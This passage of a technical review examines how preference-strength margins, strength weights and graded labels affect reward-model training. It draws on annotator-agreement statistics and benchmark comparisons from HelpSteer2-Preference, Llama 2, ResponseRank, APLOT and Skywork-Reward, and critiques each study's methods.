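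More votes would not distinguish Whitfill and Slocum's spelling correction from their medical correction, since annotators would prefer both corrections almost every time. The few dissenting votes may only reflect how easy each error is to notice. If 999 of 1,000 annotators prefer the correct spelling but only 990 prefer the correct medical advice, because ten do not recognize the error, the reward gap that best fits the votes is 6.91 for the spelling pair and 4.60 for the medical pair.

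Real annotations also show only a weak link between preference strength and agreement when votes are nearly unanimous. Khorasani and colleagues used pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset with strength labels, and held out one annotator at a time. They kept the cases in which all the other annotators, at least two people, preferred the same response. The held-out annotator agreed with the others 3.65 percentage points more often when their preferences were strong than when they were weak. Even a model that predicted agreement perfectly could therefore infer little about preference strength from it in these cases.

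Whitfill and Slocum show how treating every preference alike can lead a developer to choose the wrong language model. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical answer on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B makes small improvements on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A provides far more value. In their impossibility proof, they construct a case of this kind where the same wins and losses are consistent with different preferences between models. Any training method must then choose wrongly for at least one of those preferences.

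The argument holds only if there is a trade-off between prompts. If one policy could give the best response to every prompt, ranking the responses would be enough to identify it. In practice, a policy has limited capacity and training keeps it close to its reference model, so responses to some prompts improve at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that the loss rose on 27% of them, even though the overall loss fell. Wrong labels could explain some of those increases, but the run used no information about which examples were most important to get right.

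### What a single label leaves open

With one vote per pair, the loss treats every recorded choice as certain. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, call this a weight bias and calculate how many votes would remove it. Estimating an evenly split vote to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 97 annotations. A pair that splits 90 to 10 takes 35, but the reward gap is still very uncertain, because the true share could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, which corresponds to any gap above 1.39.

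In a toy case with only one label, one pair of responses differs by a misspelling and the other by a dangerous dose of medicine. Each pair's reward gap starts at 0, and training can change it freely. At each of three steps, training adds σ(m − Δ) to the gap, where m is the margin and Δ is the current gap.

| Margin m | Gap after 1 step | Gap after 2 steps | Gap after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.17 |
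| 1 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.84 | 2.60 |

Suppose the responses in one pair differ by a misspelling and those in another differ by a dose. Without a margin, both pairs end with a reward gap of 1.17. That figure depends only on when training stopped, and after 30 steps both gaps would be 3.37. A fixed margin of 1 gives both pairs a gap of 1.72. If annotators' grades set the margin to 0 for the misspelling and 3 for the dose, the gaps are 1.17 and 2.60.

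The example can be extended to include how easily the network detects each difference. Suppose each pair's gap is a trainable weight multiplied by the size of the difference between the network's internal representations of the two responses. If that difference is twice as large, each training step moves the weight twice as far and each unit of weight adds twice as much to the gap, so the same push widens the gap four times as fast. If the misspelling produces a difference of 2 and the wrong dose a difference of 1, three steps without a margin give gaps of 2.79 and 1.17. The trivial fault ends up with the larger gap because it is easier to detect. A margin of 3 on the medical pair raises its gap to 2.60, still slightly below the misspelling's.

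Both versions leave out generalization between pairs, which can limit a gap or widen it.

### Learning strength from other pairs

Kaufmann and colleagues developed a method for training on rankings of preferences by strength, but they also set out the case that ordinary training learns something about preference strength without such rankings. They combine the log-odds argument for the no-margin loss with a network's tendency to give similar responses similar scores. If A beats B, and C is almost identical to B, the model will probably score A above C by a similar amount. They add that RLHF would struggle to produce good policies if the sizes of the score gaps were arbitrary. This is a reason to think the gaps carry some information, but not a reason to think a serious fault gets a larger gap than a trivial one.

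The researchers tested the idea on artificial items whose true values they knew. Simulated annotators compared pairs of items, and a small neural network learned scores from their choices. The researchers then measured the correlation between the sizes of the true and learned differences in value. A correlation of 0 means the network learned nothing about the strength of preferences. Multiplying all the scores by 10 would not change the correlation.

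The network trained with the no-margin loss had a correlation clearly above 0 in all three versions of the experiment. In one version, the simulated annotators never made mistakes, so the network could not learn preference strength from disagreement and must have inferred it from how the choices related to the items' attributes. This is good evidence that implicit learning happens. But each item had only a few attributes, and one fixed function determined its value, which makes generalization much easier than it is for medical advice and poetry. Even in this setting, the researchers' own method, which also used simulated response times, matched the no-margin results with 61% to 83% of the data. They concede that the strength a model learns from choices alone can be weak or noisy.

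Knowing how strong each preference is can also help a reward model learn to rank responses. If people strongly prefer response A to C but only slightly prefer A to B, they should prefer B to C, even if nobody has compared those two. A model can't infer this from labels that record only that people preferred A both times.

Lin and colleagues also found evidence in language data. They trained an ordinary reward model on Anthropic's comparisons, divided 512 of the training pairs into five groups by the size of the reward gap, and asked GPT-4 to judge each pair 12 times. GPT-4 gave the same verdict every time for fewer than 40% of the pairs in the smallest-gap group and for more than half in the largest-gap group, where its verdicts also matched the original labels 83% of the time. The gaps therefore contained some information about consistency that single labels lacked. But GPT-4 would presumably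 also choose the corrected spelling all 12 times, since repeated answers from one language model measure how sure that model is, not how much better one response is.

### Agreed and contested pairs

If the log-odds argument is right, reward gaps should be small for pairs on which people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* tests this with human votes on pairs that the reward models had not seen in training. MultiPref has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. In about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

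The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on each dataset. They then used the reward gap to predict which of 500 held-out pairs were contested, treating a small gap as a sign of disagreement. They measured success by the probability that a random contested pair has a smaller gap than a random agreed pair, which would be 0.5 by chance.

| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
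| No-margin loss, majority label | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| No-margin loss, every annotator's vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, trained on wins only | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on graded labels | 0.615 | 0.582 |

Both no-margin models did slightly worse than chance. The second model's failure is more telling, because its training data included the split votes from which the loss should recover agreement rates. Training on every vote made the model less confident, but it did not learn which new pairs would divide people. On MultiPref, the average probability it gave to its preferred response fell from 0.79 to 0.67 for agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 for pairs that most annotators called ties.

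This is consistent with the Anthropic researchers' finding that reward gaps predict win rates well on average. A model can predict the average win rate correctly for pairs with a gap of 1, even if the preferred response gets 60% of votes in some of those pairs and 90% in others. The definition of a contested pair may also have made the task harder. It excludes pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, so the contested responses may differ more visibly than many of the agreed ones. In one MultiPref example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies are 356 and 53 words long. A reward model can easily detect that difference and give the pair a large gap, even though people disagree about which length is better.

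A single score also cannot distinguish indifference from an even split between strong opposing views. The last two models in the table predict a range of rewards for each response, so they can give a divisive response a wide range and a bland one a narrow range. The version trained only on wins beat chance at finding contested pairs, but it picked the preferred MultiPref response just 53.3% of the time. The version trained on ties, slight preferences and significant preferences found contested pairs more reliably and reached 66.4%, about the same as the no-margin model. This second version also allowed for similarity between the two responses, so the graded preferences may not account for all of the improvement.

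*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and trains on the share of annotators who chose each response. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model whose predicted rewards can cluster around several values, and do so more often when annotators are more divided. The text of a response evidently contains some information about disagreement, which ordinary reward models lose when they reduce each response to one number.

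Labels from a language model would not restore this information. *Diverging Preferences* also tested a language model as a judge on MultiPref, and the judge declared a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%).

### Predicting the annotator's grade

A more direct way to test whether a reward model has learned preference strength is to check whether its reward gaps predict the grades annotators gave. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three reward models on HelpSteer2, one with a varying margin, one with strength weights and one with soft labels. They then froze each model and fitted thresholds that converted its gaps into the dataset's seven grades. On 448 test pairs, they compared the results with those of their own model, which learns the scores and thresholds together.

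| Reward model | Exact grade | Within one grade | Average error in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength weights, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Varying margin, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Scores and thresholds learned together | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |

Choosing one of the seven grades at random would be right 14.3% of the time, so the frozen models were hardly better than guessing at the exact grade, although all three had trained on strength labels. Learning the thresholds together with the scores nearly doubled the best earlier result. (The paper's text gives higher figures elsewhere, about 55% exact and 85% within one grade. Those come from the HelpSteer3 validation set, not from this comparison.)

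Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the frozen models' gaps on the same pairs that had trained those models, which probably exaggerates the difference. Gaps are often larger on training pairs than on new ones, so the thresholds may have been wrong for the test set. The varying-margin model was within one grade for 77.8% of the training pairs but only 48.7% of the test pairs. Fitting the thresholds on separate pairs would have been a fairer test. The comparison also leaves out a no-margin model, so it does not show how much a model can learn about preference strength from wins alone.

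Afsharrad and colleagues included a no-margin model when they compared ranking errors on RewardBench. When that model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the worse response 3.83 higher on average, compared with 0.50 for their ordinal model. A difference in reward scale could explain nearly all of that gap. Dividing every no-margin score by 7.6 would leave the rankings unchanged but reduce the average to 0.50 and the largest error from 20 to 2.6, close to the ordinal model's largest of about 2.5. The number of errors does not depend on scale, so the drop from 433 errors with no margin to 282 with the ordinal model is better evidence that the labels helped.

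Whitfill and Slocum's comparison has a similar problem with scale. They asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, then trained one policy to match those amounts and another with ordinary DPO. On held-out pairs, the first policy's implicit reward gaps matched the stated amounts with 55.92% less squared error than the DPO policy's. They argue that the two policies' errors would have been similar if the amounts had contained only noise.

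The first policy's smaller error does not show that it learned the strength of preferences, because only that policy was trained to minimize this error. Suppose the amounts were noise with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A policy trained to match them would learn to predict 0 and have an average squared error of 1. If the DPO policy's gaps had the same average and variance but were unrelated to the amounts, its error would be 2. The first policy's error would be 50% smaller even though it had learned nothing about strength. A correlation between the gaps and the stated amounts, like the one Kaufmann and colleagues used, would not depend on the scale of the rewards.

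## Whether people can report preference strength reliably

The value of a varying margin depends on the accuracy of the strength labels used to set it. If an annotator labels a spelling correction "much better", a margin of 3 trains the reward model to separate the two responses' scores as widely as if the correction had fixed a dangerous dose of medicine.

### Agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference

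For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair independently. Each annotator first rated the two responses separately, then picked one of seven options and wrote a justification. Six options marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and the researchers recorded these choices as numbers from −3 to 3. The seventh was for pairs in which both responses were too bad to compare, and the researchers discarded those answers. They offered no tie option so that annotators would look for small differences instead of staying neutral.

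They measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two annotators' labels for the same pair) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

The value of κ is 1 if annotators always give the same label and 0 if their labels match no better than chance. Differences between labels are squared, so a four-step disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-step disagreement. For the raw labels κ was 0.489, meaning the squared disagreement was about half of what chance would produce.

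Averaging several labels reduces this noise. If annotators' errors are independent, a standard formula gives a reliability of 0.74 for the average of three such labels and 0.83 for the average of five. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues averaged the three closest labels for each pair, but they also removed pairs on which annotators disagreed too much. The first two examples below are theirs.

| Labels | Three closest | Result |
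|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Removed, because the labels span more than 2 points |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Removed, because the average rounds to 0 |
| −3, −1, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | Kept as "better", although two of five annotators preferred the other response |

Keeping the labels closest to each other and removing the 10% of pairs whose labels varied widely raised agreement between annotators (κ) to 0.843. Removing the 22% of samples whose average label rounded to 0 raised κ to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

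Most of the agreement in the final figure is about which response is better, rather than how much better it is. Labels that favor different responses can pass the spread filter only if they are −1 and 1, and their average rounds to 0. The labels that the researchers kept for each remaining pair therefore all favor the same response. If annotators always agreed on the better response but picked one of the three grades at random, with equal probability, κ would still be 0.86, or 0.77 if the calculation treats −1 and 1 as neighboring labels.

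The filters also removed the pairs whose preference strength is hardest to judge. This protects the reward model from labels that may favor the worse response. But many of the pairs with an average near 0 are close calls, which should receive the smallest margins. The κ of 0.878 does not measure how reliably people grade those pairs.

The averaged preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences between the separate helpfulness ratings. Among strong preferences, 93.4% came with a rating difference of 3 or 4 points. This is good evidence that annotators were consistent with themselves, but weaker evidence that their grades were accurate, because the same people gave both the preferences and the ratings during the same task.

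### Why grades drift

The words "better" and "much better" have no fixed unit, so each annotator has to decide where one ends and the other begins. Suppose one annotator calls any lead above 1.5 "much better", while another uses the phrase only for leads above 4 and calls smaller ones "better". Even if both choose the right response and use the scale consistently, a pair with a lead of 2 judged by the first annotator gets a larger margin than a pair with a lead of 3 judged by the second.

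The responses that annotators see can also change over time. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches, and the share of near-ties rose sharply as the model improved. The batches grew too, so the last seven supplied 80% of all comparisons. Meta found that annotators agreed less often when the responses were similar.

Better models can therefore make preference strength harder to measure even if annotators are just as careful. With a κ of 0.489, real differences between pairs and disagreement between annotators contribute about equally to the variation in the labels. If the real differences halved and the disagreement stayed the same, κ would fall to about 0.19.

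Chittepu and colleagues argue that comparisons avoid much of this drift. They cite research on best-worst scaling, in which people see several items and pick the best and the worst. With four items, those two choices settle five of the six possible comparisons, and nobody has to decide what a particular score means. Studies of sentiment in text and of first impressions found best-worst scaling more reliable than rating scales.

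Those studies compared single items, but a preference over preferences compares two differences. An annotator has to read two prompts and four responses, then decide whether one egg recipe beats another by more than one tax answer beats another. Chittepu and colleagues also cite MACBETH, a method in which people sort differences into verbal categories, from very weak to extreme. MACBETH supports the idea that people can judge differences, but it does not show that they should avoid grading them.

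### Ranking preferences within groups

Kaufmann and colleagues developed ResponseRank to learn preference strength from noisy signals, such as the time an annotator took to decide, the agreement between annotators, or a stated grade. Annotators produce some of these signals without any extra work. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, but some annotators are slower than others, and long responses take more time to read.

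ResponseRank therefore compares these signals only within groups where they should mean the same thing, such as all the pairs that one annotator judged. It ranks the pairs in each group from strongest to weakest and ignores the size of the differences between their signals. Training then raises the probability of this ranking under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to longer lists. For a group of two pairs, with a reward gap of Δ_s for the stronger preference and Δ_w for the weaker one, the loss is

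−log( e^Δ_s / (e^Δ_s + e^Δ_w + 1) ) − log σ(Δ_w).

The first term equals −log σ(Δ_s − m) with m = log(1 + e^Δ_w), so the stronger pair gets a varying margin that is always somewhat larger than the weaker pair's gap. When a group has only one pair, the loss becomes the ordinary no-margin loss.

Unlike Chittepu and colleagues, Kaufmann and colleagues let the gradient pass through this margin. If both gaps are 1, training pushes the stronger pair's gap up with a gradient of 0.58 and the weaker pair's gap down with a gradient of 0.15. The second term keeps the weaker preference from reversing, because when that pair's gap is 0, the second term's upward push of 0.5 always exceeds the first term's downward push.

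Kaufmann and colleagues also varied the annotators' speed in their simulations with known preference strengths. In one version, they multiplied the response times in each of five groups by a different random factor, often changing them several-fold. In another, all groups worked at the same speed. The table shows the correlation between true and learned strength when the choices and times contained no other noise.

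| How training used response times | Different speeds | Same speed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (no-margin loss) | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| As exact measurements | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| Ranked across all groups | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Ranked within groups | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Exact measurements worked best when everyone had the same speed, but when speeds differed they did much worse than using no strength information. The simulation did not include grades converted to margins, but these should involve a similar trade-off if annotators use the scale differently. Ranking within groups helped less when response times were noisier, and in the noisiest version with different speeds it raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.56.

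The researchers then trained reward models on 30 different splits of MultiPref, using annotations from 227 crowdworkers, and tested the models on RewardBench 2. Ranking pairs by agreement raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over the no-margin loss and matched that loss's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking them by the annotators' own grades raised the score by only 0.6 points, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.41).

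Response times were a poor measure of preference strength in MultiPref. Annotators also had to grade their preferences, judge separate qualities and write justifications, so the recorded times included much more than the choice itself.

The small gain from stated grades is only weak evidence against them. MultiPref had just two grades, slight and clear, and ResponseRank can learn from these only when the same annotator used both. The larger gain from agreement does not show that preference strength helped, since people can agree on a weak preference, as almost everyone would on a trivial spelling correction. Agreement may have helped by reducing the influence of doubtful labels. Even random rankings beat the no-margin loss on MultiPref's test set when both were trained for three passes through the data, so some of the benefit there came from the form of the loss. Random rankings did not help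 on RewardBench 2.

### Training on wrong strength labels

Random errors in the grades may do little harm because many of them cancel. Suppose a pair should have a margin of 2 and its current gap is 1, which gives a push of 0.73. If half the annotators overstate the strength by one grade and half understate it by one, the margins are 3 and 1 and the average push is 0.69. If they all overstate it by one grade, the push is 0.88, and collecting more labels does not correct the error.

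Afsharrad and colleagues tested their ordinal model by corrupting HelpSteer2's labels in two ways. They shifted some labels by one grade, up or down with equal probability, or replaced them with one of the seven grades at random. The table shows the average RewardBench score.

| Share of labels changed | Shifted by one grade | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
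| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

The shifts went in both directions at random, so there was no steady bias to absorb, although the researchers call the shifts systematic and say the learned thresholds absorbed them. A test in which each annotator consistently overstated or understated strength would be closer to the drift that critics of grades worry about.

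A shift of one grade also never reverses a preference, though it can turn "slightly better" into a tie or into "better". By contrast, three of the seven random grades favor the wrong response. The results therefore suggest that errors in strength harm reward models much less than errors in direction. They also suggest that exact grades add little to ranking accuracy, since changing every grade by one step left the score almost unchanged.

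Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance with 25% random labels matches the clean baseline. That holds on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, where the scores were 65.5% and 65.4%, but on RewardBench the score fell by 3.9 points. Part of that drop may be chance, because the scores for shifted labels vary by almost as much without a clear trend. They tested only their ordinal loss, and a loss with hand-set margins could respond differently.

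Chittepu and colleagues corrupted their comparisons between preferences. When they reversed 10%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random, the learned gaps matched the true strengths less well and the policies won fewer comparisons against ordinary DPO. In a second test, they made errors more likely when two preferences had similar strength. A label stayed correct with probability

σ( (m_s − m_w) / τ ),

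where m_s and m_w are the true strengths of the stronger and weaker preferences and τ sets the amount of noise. If the strengths differ by 2 points, the label is correct 88% of the time at τ = 1 and 53% of the time at τ = 16.

Raising τ from 1 to 16 did not hurt the results. With randomly selected comparisons, pairwise accuracy rose from 67.2% to 69.5% and the win rate against ordinary DPO rose from 56% to 59%. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to annotator noise. But if the strengths are differences on UltraFeedback's scale from 1 to 10, labels at τ = 16 are close to random. Even the largest possible difference, 9 points, would give a correct label only 64% of the time. If the policy does as well with such labels, the strength information cannot explain much of its performance in this test.

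### Strength labels from other models

A developer can avoid differences between annotators by taking every margin from one reward model or language-model judge. This is much cheaper than asking people and applies the same standard to the whole dataset, but the margins also contain that model's errors.

Suppose the judge that sets the margins overrates long responses. Annotators compare 100 pairs of equally good responses that differ only in length, and they choose the longer response in half of the pairs. Without a margin, a reward model learns no preference for length. If the judge sets a margin of 1 when the longer response won and 0 when the shorter one won, the reward model learns to score longer responses 0.5 higher. Collecting more pairs does not remove this bonus, because the judge makes the same error every time.

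Language-model judges can also favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that their human annotators slightly favored the second response, and contrast this with a 2023 study that found position biases of 25% to 75% in early versions of GPT-4 and Claude. Developers can reduce this bias by asking the judge to compare each pair of responses in both orders. A reward model that scores each response separately avoids position bias, but can still favor responses for their length or style.

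Different models may also disagree. Chittepu and colleagues compared UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4.1-mini on 512 prompts. The two agreed on the better response only 69% of the time, so margins taken from one could differ considerably from those taken from the other.

The "ground-truth" preference strengths in Chittepu and colleagues' experiments are differences between scores from language models. A policy whose reward gaps match these differences has learned to reproduce those models' judgments, but it may not have learned how strongly people prefer one response to another.

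## Whether margins make reward models more accurate, and whether more data removes the benefit

Most tests of reward models measure pairwise accuracy, which depends only on whether the preferred response gets the higher reward, not on how much higher. If a model scores the preferred response 5 points higher when the other contains a misspelling, but only 0.1 points higher when the other recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, its accuracy on the two pairs is 100%. It would still be 100% if the two gaps were swapped. If a margin raises accuracy, the reward model has become better at ranking responses, but it may not have learned how strong the preferences are.

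A margin can work as intended and still lower measured accuracy. In the earlier example, 40% of annotators strongly prefer one response and 60% slightly prefer the other. The varying margin makes the reward model score the 40%'s choice higher, which lowers its accuracy on the votes.

### Llama 2's results by grade

While developing Llama 2, Meta's researchers trained versions of their helpfulness reward model with no margin and with each of their two margin scales, which had maximums of 1 and 3. They reported accuracy separately for each of the annotators' grades.

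| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gains were largest on "significantly better" pairs, where Meta most wanted them. The large margin raised accuracy on these pairs by 1.6 points, which removed about 8% of the errors. The small margin alone raised it by 1.3 points, so tripling the margin added only 0.3 points.

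The researchers concluded that the larger margin hurts performance on similar responses. Accuracy on the lowest grade fell by 0.7 points from the small scale to the large one, though it was still only 0.2 points below the no-margin result. Both scales give these pairs a margin of zero, so their loss function did not change, but larger margins on other pairs reduced their share of the total gradient. Qin and colleagues similarly warn that a good margin should not overly penalize subtle differences in quality.

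The overall gain of 0.4 or 0.5 points understates the effect on strong preferences, because weak preferences outnumber strong ones in the test set. (Without a margin, accuracy is 62.5% over all pairs but 65.1% as a simple average of the four grades.) However, the results have no error bars, so half a point could be chance. The small margin leads in all four grades, but all four figures come from the same two models, so one training run that happened to go well could have raised accuracy on every grade.

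### HelpSteer2-Preference's comparison

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared no margin, a varying margin and strength weights on the same data. They trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 6,766 preference pairs, with margins or weights of 1, 2 and 3 for the three grades. Some runs started from an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and others from a reward model that the researchers had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

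The reward models were tested on RewardBench, which has four categories. Chat pairs a good answer with a bad one, and Chat-Hard pairs a great answer with a good one. Safety pairs refusals with compliant answers to unsafe requests, and Reasoning pairs correct with incorrect answers in mathematics and programming. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

| Starting point and loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
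|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, no margin | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Chat model, varying margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Chat model, strength weights | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings model, no margin | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Ratings model, varying margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Ratings model, strength weights | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

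When training started from the chat model, the margin did not change the overall score, but Safety rose by 4.1 points while Reasoning fell by 3.1 and Chat-Hard by 1.8. The ratings model scored 93.0 before any training on preferences. Training it on preferences without a margin lowered the score slightly, training with a margin did not change it, and only training with the weights improved it.

A rough calculation shows how large a lead chance could produce. Suppose two models are equally good, but only one of them is right on 6% of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, or about 180 pairs. Chance alone would typically put one model ahead by about 13 pairs, or 0.45 points. The weights' lead of 1.2 points over no margin is well above that. The margin's lead of 0.3 points, when training started from the ratings model, is within it. The calculation leaves out variation between training runs, which would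 make both leads less certain.

The researchers tuned each loss separately, which makes the comparison fairer, but they used RewardBench scores to do it. They tried three learning rates for each loss and saved a copy of the model every 10 steps, in runs of about 53 steps. From each run they tested the last copy and the three with the lowest validation loss, and they reported the highest RewardBench score. This selection raises the reported score for every loss, and raises it most for losses whose scores vary most between copies. When training started from the chat model, the no-margin loss did best at the highest learning rate tried, so an even higher rate might have improved its score. The losses with a margin or weights did best at the middle rate.

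The researchers found that 42 of their prompts shared a run of seven words with a RewardBench prompt. When they removed those prompts and retrained the best weighted model, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. This drop could be due to the lost overlap or to ordinary variation, but either way it is larger than the 0.3-point difference between the margin and no margin. Putting back the pairs on which annotators had widely disagreed lowered the score to 92.7, so the choice of pairs mattered about as much as the choice between weights and no margin.

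### The same losses with other models and data

Strength weights did not keep their advantage over margins in other models. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two datasets with graded preferences, and tested the resulting models on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The table shows the average scores for the margin and the weights.

| Dataset and model | RewardBench, margin | RewardBench, weights | RM-Bench, margin | RM-Bench, weights |
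|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 65.7% | 62.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9% | 80.0% | 60.7% | 63.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | 62.5% | 60.5% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1% | 78.1% | 65.0% | 67.3% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7% | 75.6% | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7% | 73.0% | 60.9% | 60.7% |

On RewardBench, the weights did better in five of the six settings and led by an average of 1.4 points across all six. On RM-Bench, the margin did better in four of the six and led by an average of 0.8 points across all six. Neither advantage is reliable, because the results vary so much between settings that both averages have a standard error of more than 1 point.

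With HelpSteer2 as training data, the margin led by 4.5 points for Llama but trailed by 5.1 points for Mistral. Either the best loss depends heavily on the starting model or the scores vary a lot from run to run. The earlier test with labels shifted by one grade suggests that run-to-run variation is substantial, because RewardBench scores moved by almost 4 points there with no clear trend.

Training length may explain part of the difference from HelpSteer2-Preference. Afsharrad and colleagues trained for eight passes through the data, whereas Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that their models overfitted after more than one. A margin keeps the gradient from correctly ranked pairs large for longer, so a loss that does well in a short run may not do well in a long one.

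The symmetric ordinal likelihood had the highest average on both benchmarks, at 78.5% on RewardBench and 63.8% on RM-Bench. Soft labels had the lowest, at 73.8% and 59.9%. In theory, soft labels help by limiting the size of each reward gap, but pairwise accuracy does not measure that size. The benchmark tables do not include a no-margin model, so they cannot show whether a margin is better than none.

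### Tests of fixed margins

Skywork-Reward compared eight losses for training a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on about 80,000 preference pairs. The no-margin loss had the highest RewardBench score. These are the results for that loss, a version that divides each reward gap by a constant, and the two losses that use a fixed margin m.

| Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
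|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| No margin, gap divided by a constant | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Hinge, max(0, m − Δ) | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Squared error, (Δ − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |

The comparison did not include the fixed-margin loss −log σ(Δ − m). Unlike training with the hinge loss or squared error, training with this loss keeps widening the gap Δ after it reaches m.

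The result for the hinge is also less clear than it looks. Most of its lower overall score comes from a 1.7-point drop in the Chat score, but dividing every gap by a constant lowered that score by 1.5 points, even though it should hardly affect the ranking. Such a division only changes the unit of the scores if the model can scale them freely. The squared error had a larger drop, with a Chat score 5.6 points below that of the no-margin loss.

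The training data may have left little for a margin to improve. Almost three quarters of the pairs came from Magpie, a dataset written by language models. For each prompt, its creators used another reward model to score five responses and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring one, so the responses in each pair probably already differ clearly.

Li and colleagues include a test of the fixed-margin loss itself among their baselines, using figures from an earlier study. The models started from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and were trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large preference dataset. HHH-Alignment tests whether a reward model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers, and MT-Bench contains experts' preferences between answers from six models.

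| Loss | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.5% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 69.6% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 66.1% |
| APLOT | 73.8% | 81.3% | 75.2% | 74.1% |

The fixed margin improved three of the four results by 0.8 to 1.9 points. On RewardBench, the whole gain came from Chat and Reasoning. Reasoning rose by 7.9 points, while Safety fell by 3.1. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the varying margin instead raised Safety and lowered Reasoning. These results do not show that margins reliably help on any particular type of question.

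### Larger gains from computed margins

In the table above, APLOT, Li and colleagues' method that gives hard pairs larger margins, scored almost 10 points higher on RewardBench than the no-margin loss. It had no such lead when they used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Skywork's data. That model scored 92.1 on RewardBench, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data with no margin, scored 92.5. On RM-Bench, the APLOT model scored 71.7% and Skywork's scored 70.1%.

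The smaller difference could come from the larger dataset, the stronger starting model or the quality of the baselines. In both comparisons, another team had trained the no-margin model, so differences in training could have favored either model. Li and colleagues also used APLOT to continue training Skywork's finished model, which raised its RewardBench score from 92.5 to 94.4. There was no equally long continuation without a margin to compare against, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the extra training.

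APLOT also did well with noisy labels. After the researchers assigned random labels to 20% of 20,000 pairs, its average accuracy over three tests was 76.2%, compared with 74.0% for a fixed margin of 1 and 72.4% for no margin. Most of its lead over no margin came from HHH-Alignment, where it was 8.9 points ahead. Judging by the percentages, this test appears to contain only 192 pairs, so the lead would be 17 pairs. On Unified-Feedback, APLOT led no margin by 0.3 points.

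In APLOT's formula, the margin is a weighted sum of costs, and the weights for a whole batch add up to 1. No cost exceeds 1, so the average margin in a batch of 32 pairs can be at most 0.03, which would raise the push on a tied pair from 0.500 to 0.508. Li and colleagues also tested a simpler version, PointMargin, which adds up the costs without weights. If the average cost is 0.5, its margins are about 16, and almost every pair gets a push close to 1.

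By the printed formula, APLOT has practically no margin and PointMargin has an enormous one. Yet both passed 90% validation accuracy in less than half a pass through 40,000 pairs, while the baselines had difficulty reaching that level after a full pass. Either the researchers' code rescales the margins and the printed formula is incomplete, or the size of the margin cannot explain why both versions learned faster.

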